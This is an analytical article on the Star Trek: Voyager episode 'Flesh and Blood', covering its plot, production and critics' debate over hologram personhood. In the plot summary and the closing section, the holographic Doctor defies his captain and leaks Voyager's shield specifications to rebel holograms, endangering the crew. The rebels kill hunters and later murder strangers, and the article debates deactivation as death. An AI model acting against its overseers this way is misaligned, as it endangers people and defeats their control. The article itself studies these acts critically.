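# "Flesh and Blood" (Star Trek: Voyager): hunted holograms who rebel against their makers

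## What is "Flesh and Blood", and what happens in it?

"Flesh and Blood" is a feature-length story from the seventh and last season of the American science fiction series *Star Trek: Voyager*. The UPN network broadcast it on 29 November 2000. In the story, alien hunters keep a band of holograms, which are artificial characters, as prey. The holograms kill the hunters, escape in a ship and go looking for a planet of their own. Voyager's Doctor, who is also a hologram, sides with them against his captain for a time.

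The series ran from January 1995 to May 2001. According to Tropedia's *Star Trek* page, an alien device pulls the starship Voyager across the galaxy in the first episode. Captain Kathryn Janeway destroys the device to prevent its misuse, which leaves her ship seventy-five years' travel from home. The crew spend the next seven seasons trying to get from the distant Delta Quadrant back to the Alpha Quadrant, where Earth is.

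### Holograms, the Doctor and the Hirogen

A hologram in *Star Trek* is a computer program that appears as a solid figure of light and force fields, able to hold a scalpel or throw a punch. Characters also call holograms "photonic", and the rebels in this story call everybody else "organics". Most holograms exist only on a holodeck, a room that simulates places and people, normally with safety controls that prevent injury. Much of the plot depends on the fact that switching a hologram off (deactivation) makes the figure vanish but keeps the program in storage, so somebody can start it again later.

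The Doctor, played by Robert Picardo, is Voyager's Emergency Medical Hologram, or EMH. Starfleet, which operates the ship, designed the program as a short-term stand-in for a human physician. The accident that strands Voyager also kills the ship's doctor. According to TV Tropes, the crew then switch on the EMH and tell him he is the only medic aboard. He never gets a replacement. At first he can exist only in rooms with holographic projectors, but he later acquires the mobile emitter, a small device that carries his program and projects him wherever he goes.

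The Hirogen are a nomadic people whose culture is based on hunting intelligent prey. They travel in packs led by an alpha, with a beta as second in command. "Flesh and Blood" is a sequel to an earlier Hirogen story, "The Killing Game", which UPN showed on 4 March 1998. In that story, the Hirogen capture Voyager, suppress the crew's memories and hunt them through holodeck simulations, chiefly a French town under German occupation in 1944. According to Reactor's *The Killing Game, Part II*, the Hirogen leader, Karr, thinks holodecks could keep Hirogen culture from spreading itself too thin, because his people could hunt simulated prey instead of wandering in small scattered parties. Janeway works this out and makes a truce with him. One of Karr's men, who has come to believe in the Nazi part he is playing, kills him, and the fighting resumes. It ends when Janeway gives the Hirogen the means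 to build their own holodecks and they leave in peace.

Her idea was that they could go on hunting without killing anyone. "Flesh and Blood" picks the matter up about three years later.

### The production

Jack Monaco pitched the premise. Epsicokhan (2000), in *[VOY] Jammer's Review*, posted two weeks after the broadcast, lists the credits for each part. Bryan Fuller wrote the teleplay of Part I from a story he wrote with Monaco and Raf Green, and Mike Vejar directed it. Green and Kenneth Biller, who was also running the series that year, wrote the teleplay of Part II from a story by Fuller and Green, and David Livingston directed it.

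UPN showed the two parts on one evening as a television movie, a format the series had already used for "The Killing Game" and "Dark Frontier". Later broadcasts split the story into two episodes of about 45 minutes, the ninth and tenth of the season. The M0vie Blog's *Star Trek* (2019) review of Part I says DVD and streaming editions keep it as one long episode. Microsoft's store, however, lists it as two.

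### The plot

The story opens with two Hirogen hunting a group that includes Starfleet officers and Romulan soldiers through a jungle. The group ambushes and kills the hunters. Aboard Voyager, meanwhile, the Doctor asks the first officer, Chakotay, to let him attend a medical symposium. Chakotay refuses because the symposium is two weeks behind them. Then Voyager receives a Hirogen distress call.

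Chakotay leads a party to its source, a Hirogen training base. The jungle inside turns out to be one large holodeck, convincing enough to fool Voyager's sensors, and somebody has disabled all the safety controls. Forty-three Hirogen are dead. Keith R.A. DeCandido's *Flesh and Blood*, a recap and review for Tor.com, lists the weapons the party identifies as a Starfleet phaser rifle and a bat'leth, the curved sword of the warlike Klingons. These weapons don't belong in the Delta Quadrant, but they came with the holodeck technology because the Hirogen copied all their holographic prey from Voyager's database, according to TrekCore's *Flesh and Blood, Part I Trivia*.

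One Hirogen, a young engineer called Donik (Ryan Bollman), survived the killing by hiding. The sight of Starfleet uniforms terrifies him. The Hirogen at first blame the massacre on a malfunction, but Donik had modified the holograms to learn and adapt, because cleverer prey made for better hunting. The holograms became self-aware, killed the hunters, moved their programs to a ship with holographic projectors and left.

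A second Hirogen ship answers the distress call. Janeway feels responsible for the technology and persuades the ship's alpha to let her join the pursuit. They catch up with what seems to be the fugitives' vessel, but Ensign Harry Kim can detect no engines, weapons or shields on it. The vessel is a hologram hiding a bomb. The explosion wrecks the Hirogen ship, and Voyager lowers its shields to bring the survivors aboard. While the shields are down, the real fugitives appear, open fire and transport the Doctor off Voyager.

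Their leader is Iden (Jeff Yagher), who has the form of a Bajoran. The Bajorans are a religious people from the Alpha Quadrant who lived for decades under military occupation by their neighbours, the Cardassians. Iden shares their faith, and the Doctor finds him praying for the Hirogen who died at the base. According to Memory Alpha, the fan-maintained *Star Trek* encyclopedia, Iden was his alpha's favourite prey and "died" violently at his hands many times before he finally killed the alpha. He then stole a ship, freed the other holograms on his station and attacked more stations.

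The Doctor protests that he has left a sickbay full of wounded. Iden answers that he has wounded too, because several of his people are malfunctioning. The Doctor says they need an engineer, but does what he can, and while treating them he discovers that Donik's modifications make them feel pain. Iden invites him to stay. The Doctor declines, saying he has a good life among colleagues who respect him, but Iden doubts that any organic really regards him as an equal. To make their case, the holograms switch the Doctor off and load the memories of one of their number into his program, so that he experiences a Hirogen hunt as the prey. Afterwards he is angry, but also more sympathetic to them.

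The fugitives most need a generator that can project them anywhere on a planet's surface. Kejal (Cindy Katz), a hologram in Cardassian form whom Iden named after the Bajoran word for "freedom", has taught herself engineering and built one, but it does not yet work properly. The Doctor suggests asking B'Elanna Torres, Voyager's half-Klingon chief engineer, for help. Iden distrusts the idea because Voyager is working with the Hirogen, but he lets the Doctor go back and try.

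The talks fail. Janeway refuses to hand over more technology because the technology she first gave away led to a massacre. She offers instead to deactivate the holograms, store them aboard Voyager and find them a new world. The Doctor accuses her of treating them as she would never treat organics, and Iden refuses outright. Sickbay is full, so some of the rescued Hirogen are recovering in the mess hall. During the argument, the Hirogen riot and take Neelix, the ship's cook, hostage. One sends a signal before security can stop them, and two more Hirogen ships set course for Voyager.

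Torres, Donik and Seven of Nine, a crew member who was once part of the cybernetic Borg, have prepared a pulse that should shut down the holograms from a distance. The two ships start shooting at each other, and Janeway orders the Doctor to the mess hall to tend the injured. He goes to sickbay instead, copies the specifications of Voyager's shields, and defects. He gives Iden the shield frequencies so that the holograms can transport him to their ship. When Voyager fires the pulse, the holograms use his data to turn it back. The feedback destroys the dish that sent the pulse and overloads Voyager's main reactor. Torres contains the reactor and loses consciousness. With Voyager's shields gone, Iden finds Torres by scanning for Klingon life signs and abducts her. The Doctor, who did not know Iden planned this, is furious.

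Janeway first suspects that somebody has tampered with the Doctor's program. Chakotay suggests that he may simply believe in the holograms' cause. The two Hirogen ships arrive and take back their wounded, all except Donik, who asks to stay on Voyager and put right what he started. The new alpha is glad to be rid of him and warns Janeway that her ship will be prey if she comes near this hunt. Donik then shows her how to follow in the Hirogen ships' wake, where their sensors can't detect Voyager.

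On Iden's ship, Torres wants nothing to do with her kidnappers. The Doctor compares them to the Maquis, the rebels she fought alongside against the Cardassians before joining Voyager's crew, and she grudgingly agrees to look at the generator. She finds it hard to work beside Kejal, who looks Cardassian, but grows to like her. Iden has already chosen a planet and named it Ha'Dara, "home of light" in Bajoran. It appeals to him because its surface is deadly to organic life. With the Hirogen close behind, the holograms hide in a nebula. Torres works out how to repair the generator there but does not immediately tell them.

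Iden has begun to talk of giving his people a religion in which he is the liberator and the Doctor is the "Great Healer". From the nebula he detects a ship from another people, the Nuu'Bari, with three holograms aboard. He transports the holograms to his own vessel and destroys the ship, killing its crew of two. The holograms turn out to be simple labourers with about forty basic routines each, unable to understand what has happened to them. Torres tells Iden that no upgrade could make them think, and he accuses her of prejudice. The killings appal Torres, the Doctor and Kejal.

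The pursuing Hirogen catch up at Ha'Dara and attack. Voyager then emerges from behind them and fires, disabling their weapons and shields. Janeway means to stop the battle, but with the shields down, Iden beams hunters to the surface without their weapons. Ex Astris Scientia's *Star Trek Voyager (VOY) Season 7 Reviews* gives their number as 34. He also has the working generator sent down. Then he switches off the Doctor, takes the mobile emitter for himself and leads his people down to hunt the Hirogen.

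Published accounts disagree about who ends the hunt. In DeCandido's recap, Torres persuades Kejal, who is no killer, to turn against Iden, and Kejal deactivates the holograms from the ship. Ex Astris Scientia says Torres does it with Kejal's help, and The M0vie Blog's review of Part II credits them jointly. Memory Alpha names only Torres and says she disabled the generator. TrekCore's page of guest characters credits the Doctor, which is almost certainly wrong because Iden has already switched him off. This is probably a copying error, since TrekCore's wording is otherwise very close to Memory Alpha's. Memory Alpha's claim about the generator is also doubtful, because the Doctor goes down to the planet shortly afterwards without his emitter, which would require a running generator. The most likely reading is that Torres and Kejal together shut down the individual programs and left the generator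 on, though the accounts do not settle which of them gave the command.

Iden stays active because the emitter makes him independent of the ship's computer. Torres restarts the Doctor and sends him down with a weapon. He finds Iden about to kill the Hirogen beta and tells him to stop. Iden refuses, and the Doctor shoots him. The blast damages Iden's program beyond recovery, and unlike the others, he has no stored copy to restart.

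Chakotay takes Voyager's shuttle, the *Delta Flyer*, into the toxic atmosphere and picks up Torres and the five surviving Hirogen. The Hirogen leave after Neelix talks the beta out of resuming the hunt. Neelix offers him a choice of stories to take home, either that a hologram had to save his life or that he destroyed the holograms and their ship.

Kejal is the only surviving rebel hologram still running. The others are intact but inactive in their ship's database. Janeway offers Kejal a place on Voyager, but she declines because the holograms' ship is her home, according to Memory Alpha. Donik volunteers to stay with her. He says he reprogrammed these holograms once and it brought suffering to both sides. He and Kejal plan to adjust the others' programs before there is more bloodshed, and Janeway lets them go. Back on Voyager, the Doctor offers to surrender his mobile emitter and accept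 any punishment she chooses. Janeway lets him keep the emitter and declines to punish him because she cannot penalise him for being who he is.

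## Why do the holograms turn on the hunters, and why does their leader become the villain?

The holograms kill the hunters because the Hirogen have spent three years making them better at fighting. Each change made sense to someone who wanted a good hunt. The Hirogen say at first that the holograms malfunctioned, but the rest of the story contradicts them.

### How the hunters built the revolt

The revolt began because the hunters were bored. *Another 'Flesh and Blood' review* (Amy, 2000), a post on the fan news site TrekToday, quotes G.J. Donnelly of *TV Guide*, who describes them as tired of the same old game and wanting more challenging prey. Donnelly adds that *Star Trek: The Next Generation* told this story earlier and better in "Elementary, Dear Data", where a holodeck Moriarty strengthened to test the android Data becomes self-aware.

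According to Memory Alpha, Donik's alpha ordered him to make the prey formidable and self-aware. TV Tropes quotes the scene in which Janeway reviews his modifications and lists better memory, a thorough set of tactical algorithms and expandable data processing. DeCandido's *Flesh and Blood* also includes self-awareness among Donik's improvements. If that is right, the alpha deliberately asked for self-aware holograms, though he may not have understood what he was asking for.

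The holograms are also programmed to feel pain. When the Doctor asks why, Kejal says that hunters get no satisfaction from killing something that doesn't suffer. Her explanation concerns the hunters' enjoyment rather than the prey's skill, though pain also gives the prey a reason to dodge the next shot.

The holograms also improve because each one that is killed returns for the next hunt remembering how it died. These memories made Iden a better opponent, but they also left him with many grievances against the alpha hunter who kept killing him.

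Only the holodeck's safety controls still protected the Hirogen. Donik tells Janeway that the holograms took over a training exercise and removed the controls themselves. He is not entirely reliable, because he calls the incident a malfunction in the same conversation, but no published account of the story blames anyone else.

By then the holograms had learned to exploit being holograms, as well as the abilities Donik had given them. In the opening scene they wait underwater for the hunters, since they don't need to breathe. When two Hirogen block the mouth of a cave with a boulder, the holograms project themselves on the other side.

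Torres tells Janeway that the holograms aren't malfunctioning and that the Hirogen want them to fight back. Her explanation seems correct for the massacre at the base, but it explains less of what came afterwards. The Hirogen wanted prey that fought inside the holodeck, and nobody designed the holograms to steal a ship, raid other stations or look for a planet. Their capacity to learn allowed them to develop those aims themselves.

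Robert Picardo gave a slightly different origin for that capacity in an interview from mid-October 2000, some weeks before the broadcast. He said the Hirogen had given their prey an adaptive learning matrix "based on the Doctor's own program", as relayed in *Robert Picardo Talks 'Flesh And Blood'* (Christian, 2000). That would make the Doctor something like the rebels' ancestor and give a literal sense to Iden's description of him in the second half as "the Father of us all".

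The broadcast version probably doesn't say this. DeCandido, Epsicokhan and Memory Alpha all trace the holograms' abilities to Donik's work. None of them mentions the Doctor's program, which would be an odd omission from a story about his kinship with the holograms. Iden's line can plausibly be read as flattery. Picardo's summary also differs from the finished film in saying that the holograms take the Doctor to modify their planetary projectors, which Torres does on screen. He may have been describing an earlier draft.

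### Who is responsible?

Janeway considers herself at least partly responsible for the Hirogen hunters' deaths. The M0vie Blog quotes her telling Chakotay that Starfleet technology killed them. Chakotay replies that holodecks aren't inherently violent and that the Hirogen died because of what they did with theirs.

Kenneth Biller had wanted from the beginning to question Janeway's sharing of technology. In August 2000, *Fandom.com Interviews Kenneth Biller* (Christian, 2000) reported him as saying that Janeway had been trading and giving away technology all along, hoping that replicators would feed people and databases would educate them, and would now see such technology used for violence. In another interview, Biller used the American gun lobby's slogan that people, not guns, kill people, and said that Janeway has to ask herself whether she gave the Hirogen guns or was trying to give them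 a database.

Darren Mooney, who writes The M0vie Blog, objects that this portrayal of Janeway hardly fits the series, where she almost never hands out technology. In the early seasons she flatly refused to give any to the Kazon, a hostile people near the start of Voyager's route. Mooney also finds her self-reproach half-hearted, because the story ends with her leaving a Hirogen and a hologram unsupervised with the same equipment. DeCandido is kinder about the original gift, because fighting between the crew and the Hirogen had already killed several people and the holodecks were the only way to stop it. DeCandido wishes the script had explained this.

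How much blame Janeway bears depends on what she could have foreseen. She gave the Hirogen holodeck technology for hunting, but she had no particular reason to think they would make their targets conscious and able to suffer. But her own ship's doctor was a hologram who had grown far beyond his original design, so the possibility was not remote.

The Hirogen asked for holographic prey that could think and feel, then killed it repeatedly for sport. In a review of the whole season, Epsicokhan (2001, *Jammer's Review*) suggested that people shouldn't create artificial beings that resemble sentient ones unless they are ready for the ethical consequences. He also noted that the Hirogen maintain there is no issue because they consider the holograms equipment.

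In *Beyond the Subroutines*, an essay for TrekToday, Davenport (2001) argues that Iden is responsible for his own actions, and that neither Janeway nor the Hirogen are to blame. In Davenport's view, a hologram confined to its original routines can't be blamed for anything, but one that has grown past them makes choices that its makers aren't responsible for. Davenport therefore attributes Iden's decline to his personality and rejects bad programming as an excuse.

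This argument is persuasive about some of the killings but much less so about others. The Doctor distinguishes between them near the end, when he tells Iden, "First you kill in self-defense, then you murder in cold blood." At the training base, the holograms killed people who were hunting them and would have continued the next day. The Hirogen had built the fighters and given them the motive, so it seems too generous to say they bear no responsibility for those deaths. But the Nuu'Bari crew, who were killed later, had never hunted anyone on Iden's ship, and nothing Donik programmed required their deaths.

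The Cynic's Corner, a review site quoted in *Three New Voyager reviews* (Amy, 2000), also blames Torres because she got the generator working. Without it, Iden could not have taken his followers down to the planet to kill Hirogen.

### Iden's decline

In the first half, Iden is a killer with scruples. He prays for the dead hunters, asking the Prophets, the gods of the Bajorans, to guide their souls to the Celestial Temple. He says, reasonably, that it is difficult to make peace with people whose sole purpose is to kill you. He lets the Doctor go back to Voyager, as he promised. He even offers a partial defence of abducting Torres, pointing out that he could have destroyed Voyager while its shields were down but didn't.

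Iden's ideas about culture change first. The Doctor offers to teach the new colony about art and mentions Verdi, da Vinci and a Vulcan called T'Leel. Iden isn't interested, because these artists are organic and he doesn't want his people to imitate their oppressors. By the same reasoning, the Prophets belong to organics too, so he replaces them. In his new scripture, men of flesh enslaved the holograms until Iden, the man of light, rose up, slew the mighty alpha and led his people to freedom. When he says the people will pray to the Doctor too, the Doctor answers that he likes appreciation but has no interest in worship.

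According to TV Tropes, Iden cannot stop being religious because Donik's holograms came with the beliefs of the people they were modelled on. He can only change what he worships, and once he has ruled out everything organic, only holograms are left. No dialogue confirms this explanation, but it fits the order of events.

Iden next kills the crew of a Nuu'Bari mining ship. Its captain greets him politely but, once the ship's holograms are gone, threatens to send security vessels after the thieves. Iden therefore has a practical motive for destroying the ship, to leave no witnesses, but he was hiding from the Hirogen and had no need to approach it.

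At Ha'Dara, Iden could plausibly claim self-defence again, because the Hirogen attack first. But he loses that excuse almost at once when he chooses to hunt them. The air is just breathable enough to keep the unarmed Hirogen alive for a while, but they are too weak to put up much of a fight. Weiss, his second in command, asks who the prey is now, and the Doctor calls it a massacre.

### Why Kejal and not Iden?

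Kejal came out of the same program of modifications, but she turns away from violence. Epsicokhan, in the December 2000 review, thought this contrast one of the most interesting things in the story. Epsicokhan traces Iden's megalomania to his hatred of the Hirogen and to violent tendencies that they programmed into him and he can't overcome, while Kejal grows beyond hers. The review asks, without answering, whether the difference came from fate or from their different purposes and experiences.

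It fits poorly with Davenport's essay. If Iden could not overcome his programming, it is harder to hold him wholly responsible for what he did. Davenport would say that Kejal proves he could have, since she chose to betray him for the common good. But Kejal's success does not show that Iden could do the same, particularly since he was his alpha's favourite target.

The forms the holograms wear don't explain much about their behavior. Mark Oshiro, who reviewed the series on the blog Mark Watches, complains that the script is vague about how closely Donik's holograms follow their templates. He worries that if Iden's extremism comes from his template, the story would be suggesting that Bajorans slide easily into fanaticism. Oshiro thinks this implication is accidental, and the other characters support his reading. Weiss, who looks like a Starfleet officer, is the most bloodthirsty of the three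 main holograms. He wants to kill Voyager's crew at the first opportunity, and Iden restrains him. The gentlest of the three looks like a Cardassian, the species that once occupied Bajor.

Experience is a more plausible explanation. Kejal has taught herself engineering, so she has something to do besides fight. She also spends much of the second half working beside Torres, who tells her that warriors may get the glory but engineers build societies. When Kejal protests at the end that the Hirogen are hunters, Torres replies that Kejal isn't one. But Kejal changes late. After the Nuu'Bari killings she excuses herself by saying that Iden is in charge, and Mooney points out that she went along with nearly everything before the final hunt. Iden has good company too, since the Doctor argues with him throughout. The script never really explains why Kejal listened and Iden didn't.

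### What the makers intended

Bryan Fuller told the magazine *Cinefantastique* that Jack Monaco's pitch was a very simple one about oppressed holograms who fight back. It apparently had no messiah. Fuller added the religion while writing the first half, to make Iden more interesting. A Bajoran hologram would have Bajoran beliefs, and Fuller wondered how these might lead to megalomania. Biller then proposed modeling Iden on Fidel Castro, as a vigorous leader who starts with very good intentions but whose ego gets in the way.

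When Picardo read the script, the holograms' leader reminded him of David Koresh, whose sect fought a deadly siege with federal agents near Waco, Texas, in 1993, or possibly Jim Jones, who led more than nine hundred followers to their deaths in Guyana in 1978. He was surprised when one of the writers told him the model was Castro. By October he was mentioning both Waco and Cuba to interviewers and calling the story a parable about how a cult forms and how ideals can go wrong.

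In the Castro version, the cause is just but its leader corrupts it, so the holograms' grievance remains valid despite him. The cult version treats the followers' devotion itself as the danger, and the cause matters mostly because it draws them in. Iden starts out as a Castro figure and ends up close to a cult leader. One of Mooney's readers thought even the Castro comparison was too crude, since it turns the head of an anti-colonial government into a madman with a messiah complex.

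Mooney attributes the change to the writers, crediting Fuller with the ambiguities of the first half and blaming Biller for the second, in which Iden becomes a monster with hardly any preparation. The halves do differ, but Fuller's own account doesn't support dividing the blame so neatly. He was already thinking about megalomania when he made Iden religious, and he shares the story credit for the second half.

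### Does Iden's villainy spare the story its hard question?

At the end of the first half, the holograms' known victims are the people who hunted them, and it is hard to say whether Janeway's offer to store them is good enough. An hour later Iden is murdering strangers, so that question can go unanswered.

DeCandido, who gave the film 6 out of 10, calls making Iden a lunatic "a narrative cheat" because it makes the Doctor's decision easier and the arguments less convincing. DeCandido also criticises the acting, finding no discernible personality in Jeff Yagher's Iden as antihero, resistance leader or madman. Jeff Bond of *Eon Magazine*, who gave the film a C- according to Amy, thought him bland. Some of DeCandido's readers had the same objection to the plot, and one said that ninety minutes left plenty of room for a legitimate conflict of interests.

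Mooney's criticism is more political and reads "Flesh and Blood" as a slave-revolt story that takes the wrong side. The holograms fight and die for their masters' amusement, like Spartacus and his fellow gladiators. Their leader gives Kejal a name that means "freedom" and promises his people a land of their own, as Moses does in Exodus. Mooney also sees a return to the similar history of the Kazon, who were enslaved by the Trabe and overthrew them. The series showed the result as chaos.

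Mooney, following the critic Erik Sofge, traces both to Karel Čapek's *R.U.R.*, the 1920 play that introduced the word "robot". Čapek's robots are artificial workers who rise up and destroy humanity instead of asking for equality. Iden doesn't want to destroy organics at first. He chooses Ha'Dara because organics can't live there, and a people bent on exterminating them would have little use for such a planet. In the second half, he moves some way towards Čapek's ending.

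Mooney's best evidence is that the episode shows the dead Hirogen at the base and the wounded ones in beds aboard Voyager, but gives no comparable count of the holograms' deaths. Mooney argues that the Nuu'Bari scene exists only to establish that Iden is the villain, which is why the captain is so friendly. Mooney also complains that Iden never gets to argue his case to Janeway as an equal. This is slightly overstated, since in DeCandido's recap Iden refuses her offer and tells her she is no different from the Hirogen. But the exchange is short, and the Doctor does most of the pleading.

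Mooney offers a more speculative explanation, that the series kept returning to slave revolts because its makers had lived through the 1992 Los Angeles riots. Early production documents named Kazon factions after the city's street gangs, which gives the idea some support in the case of the Kazon. Fuller, Biller and Picardo did not mention the riots in anything they said about "Flesh and Blood".

Oshiro liked the film better than Mooney did and accepts that the Doctor's moral crisis needs Iden as an antagonist. But Oshiro objects to the familiar plot in which someone fights oppression, goes too far and turns out to be just as bad as the oppressors. Oshiro considers Iden's crimes horrific, but far less so than a system that gave people the ability to suffer and then made suffering their whole existence. The first half seems to be leading up to a condemnation of the Hirogen for that, but the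 second half shifts the blame to Iden and never properly shifts it back.

Epsicokhan defends the story, giving it three and a half stars out of four and calling it the best of the season so far. He concedes that Iden's turn is probably "a bit extreme and sudden" but finds it reasonably portrayed, and he credits Yagher with urgency and sincerity. He sees no clear heroes in the film, since Janeway is closer to an antagonist than a heroine for much of it, and both Iden and the Doctor have a case. He considers the final hunt the weak part because it is rushed and less subtle than the arguments before it.

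Davenport defends Iden's decline, arguing that "Flesh and Blood" is about choices and that holograms with free will must be able to choose badly. Davenport likens Iden to Gul Dukat, the Cardassian villain of *Star Trek: Deep Space Nine* who gradually loses his mind, and to Janeway, with Iden as an extreme version of a leader who is sure of having done the right thing. This defense has some merit, because a story in which every hologram was a blameless victim would also have been too simple.

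But Davenport shows only that a free hologram could become a murderer. DeCandido complains that the writers needed Iden to become one, and the timing supports this complaint. Janeway refuses the generator and the Doctor defects before Iden has harmed anybody outside the fight with the Hirogen and Voyager. His later crimes make her caution look wise, but she knew nothing of them when she made her offer.

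## Are the holograms persons, and was the Doctor right to help them?

Whether Janeway's offer to store Iden and the other holograms was fair depends on what they are. Switching them off is a sensible precaution if they are elaborate hunting equipment, but if they are persons with rights, she was threatening the liberty of everyone on their ship.

### The evidence for personhood

The holograms learn, feel pain, remember dying and hold religious beliefs. A sceptic can discount all of this because someone else gave it to them. Donik added the learning and the pain, and Memory Alpha's *Iden* traces Iden's faith to the Bajoran militiaman who served as his template. One of Darren Mooney's readers at The M0vie Blog has trouble seeing even the Doctor as sentient, since anyone can alter him by pushing a button, and would have reset him well before this episode.

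This objection is weaker than it seems, because where an ability came from has little bearing on whether someone has it. People don't design their own capacity for pain either, and most get their first religion from their parents. Drugs and head injuries can change a human personality too.

The most convincing evidence that the holograms are persons is that they do things nobody planned. Kejal taught herself engineering and built a generator that no hunter would have wanted her to have. Iden rejected the religion he started with, which a program that could only recite Bajoran prayers would not have done.

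Iden also chose Bajoran names for Kejal and the planet. Mooney compares the name Kejal to the Irish name Saoirse, which also means "freedom" and was popular in the 1920s, after Irish independence. Because Kejal didn't choose her name, it is better evidence about Iden than about her.

Kejal's change of mind at Ha'Dara is stronger evidence that she is a person. She had good reason to hate the Hirogen, yet she acted against her own side because of a moral argument for sparing them. Nothing in Donik's work was meant to make prey show mercy to hunters. Oshiro sees a similar change in Torres, who comes to regard Kejal as her own person.

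### The Nuu'Bari labourers

The three holograms that Iden takes from the mining ship show none of this. The table compares them with three holograms who show it. The Doctor's entry draws on Memory Alpha, which describes how he took up hobbies, made close friends and fell in love.

| | Original purpose | Growth beyond it | Choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Doctor | Short-term medical stand-in | Hobbies, friendships, love | Defects from Voyager, then opposes Iden |
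| Iden | Prey | Plans a colony, invents a religion | Frees other holograms, later murders strangers |
| Kejal | Prey | Teaches herself engineering | Follows Iden, then turns against him |
| The three labourers | Manual work | None; about forty basic routines | None |

Kejal's abilities make her a person, not the fact that she is a hologram, since the labourers are holograms too. A reader commenting on DeCandido's *Flesh and Blood* argues that "holographic rights" makes no more sense than "vertebrate rights", because only some vertebrates and only some holograms are thinking beings. The same reader dislikes the word "hologram" here, because these characters are artificial intelligences and the hologram is only how they appear to other people.

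Iden assumes that every hologram matters, which is as mistaken as the Hirogen's assumption that none do. His hope of upgrading the labourers wasn't foolish, since Donik had turned ordinary holodeck characters into Iden's own people. But Torres judged that it couldn't work with these three, and she knows the engineering better than he does. Even if she was wrong, a program that might become a person is not yet a captive, and its possible future could not justify killing two people.

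Mooney accepts that people could use some holograms without enslaving anybody, but he objects to how the writers use the labourers. He thinks the labourers are there to discredit Iden's cause by suggesting that nobody could be expected to tell a thinking hologram from a mindless one. That would excuse the Hirogen, and also the Lokirrim, a people from an earlier episode who face a revolt by their photonic servants.

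Mooney is probably right about the effect on viewers, but the excuse doesn't work. The Hirogen knew the difference, because they had ordered the cleverer kind. Iden's mistake about the labourers doesn't affect whether he was right about himself.

### Janeway against the Doctor

Janeway bases her case on her guilt over the dead hunters, which makes her want to contain the technology and stop sharing it. Epsicokhan adds that she refuses to expose other people to such dangerous holograms. The Doctor believed that Voyager's crew was helping the Hirogen only because it didn't know the whole story, so he expected to persuade her, but she still refuses after hearing it.

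Janeway has a point about the generator, which Iden later uses to stage a massacre. But if the holograms are persons, she has a duty to them as well as a duty to contain the technology, and her duty to them is stronger because she had a part in their creation. Davenport thinks she misses this because she sees them as offshoots of her own mistake. DeCandido enjoys the moment when the Doctor won't let her avoid an argument about holographic rights. The series had already established that some holograms, including the Doctor, are sentient, so DeCandido thinks she can't treat the question as a distraction.

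When Janeway offers to store the holograms until she can find them a world, the Doctor replies, "You wouldn't even be considering this if they were flesh and blood!" The film takes its title from this line.

He is at least half right. A captain might well disarm and confine organic fugitives who had just blown up a ship. But when the Hirogen aboard Voyager riot, Janeway simply returns them to their own people. She had also favored an organic over a hologram earlier, when she told the Doctor to deactivate himself because holograms frightened Donik. TV Tropes describes the Doctor as plainly hurt by the order.

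The holograms were also not entirely free to refuse Janeway's proposal. In DeCandido's recap, she tells Iden that she could deactivate his people by force but would rather they volunteered. Iden replies that she is no different from the Hirogen, which is unfair, since she takes no pleasure in his people's suffering and means to find them a home. But she was working with the Hirogen at the time, and he had no assurance that she wouldn't hand his people over once they were deactivated. The holograms had also spent their whole lives being restarted when it suited somebody else.

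Voyager could perhaps have escorted the holograms out of the hunters' reach without giving them any new technology. Nobody in DeCandido's recap suggests it.

### Is forced deactivation rescue, imprisonment or death?

Epsicokhan asks whether deactivating such beings would amount to imprisonment or a death sentence, and leaves the question open. Davenport calls shutting off the Doctor "a metaphorical death".

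Being stored probably doesn't feel like prison or death to the hologram. In "Living Witness", a fourth-season episode, a copy of the Doctor restarts centuries after the events he remembers. TrekCore quotes him telling the people around him that what is ancient history to them is yesterday to him. A stored hologram doesn't have to live through its confinement as a prisoner does. Storage is more like being under anaesthetic if somebody eventually reactivates the hologram, but if nobody does, it differs from death only in theory.

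People count the stored rebels differently for this reason. TV Tropes counts six survivors, presumably the five Hirogen and Kejal, and lists the other holograms among the dead although their programs are intact.

Consent matters as much as the promise to restart. Janeway recognized this in the first-season episode "Eye of the Needle", when the Doctor complains to her that people switch him off without asking whether it is convenient. According to dialogue quoted on the discussion site MetaFilter, she offers to let him turn himself off or prevent others from doing it.

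By that standard, storing the holograms on Voyager would have rescued those who agreed to it and imprisoned the rest, even if they never experienced the time passing. An emergency might have justified storing them without consent, since a doctor may treat an unconscious patient who can't give it. But Iden's people were awake, and he had refused on their behalf, though he may not have consulted all of them.

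### The Doctor's choices

A memory that the rebels load into the Doctor's program first draws him towards them. In it, a Hirogen throws a weapon at his feet and orders him to pick it up. He refuses, the hunter calls him worthless prey, and he is killed with a blade. DeCandido says that the holograms "pretty much torture" him to make a point.

The memory is good evidence of what the Hirogen did, because one of the rebels lived through it. But it doesn't show whether Iden can be trusted, and it leaves the Doctor in a poor state to judge that. TV Tropes suggests that the Doctor has Stockholm syndrome, the attachment that some hostages form to their captors. Iden also undermines his own argument. He asks the Doctor whether Voyager's crew deactivate him when they don't need him, but his own people then switch the Doctor off without permission so they can load the memory.

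The Doctor's sympathy is still reasonable, and so is his first decision to go back and plead their case. His defection is much harder to defend. Janeway was about to shut down a shipload of people against their will, and he could justifiably have refused to help her, or even have warned them. Instead he gave Iden the frequencies needed to get through Voyager's shields. He seems to have meant these mainly as a way to leave, but he also handed over the full specifications, which he had copied. Everyone aboard might have died if Torres had not contained the reactor.

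The Doctor had some reason to trust Iden, who had kept his word and let him return to Voyager. But he risked other people's lives on that trust without telling them. He also abandoned wounded patients, after protesting when Iden made him do the same. Davenport calls the betrayal a spur-of-the-moment and very human irrationality, which seems right as an explanation but doesn't excuse much.

Torres is the first to suffer from the Doctor's help to the rebels. He had praised her skills to Iden, which helped to make her a target, though he never intended the abduction. He then compares the rebels with the Maquis, and the comparison is fair as far as their cause goes, because both groups took up arms against people who had treated them brutally. But it doesn't justify the kidnapping, since Torres chose to join the Maquis and nobody asked her this time. The Doctor assures her that Iden will release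 her when she is well enough, and she can hardly believe that he means it.

By the time he kills Iden, the Doctor has much better reasons. He is protecting an unarmed Hirogen, and nobody can switch Iden off from the ship. Most people would accept force in those circumstances if Iden were organic. The shot is still troubling because it is final, unlike Iden's many deaths in the hunts. DeCandido's recap and Memory Alpha's page do not mention whether the Doctor knows this when he fires.

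Iden asks the Doctor whether he would really kill one of his own to save an organic. The Doctor replies that Iden has taught him that he is not "one of your own". Mooney finds this lesson bleak. He reads the story through the 1990s American idea of colour blindness, which treated any talk of racial difference as divisive. On this reading, Iden becomes dangerous as soon as he tells the Doctor that holograms have something in common, and the Doctor redeems himself by deciding that he is a crew member first and a hologram second. Mooney also notes that the Doctor ends up hunting Iden much as the Hirogen once did.

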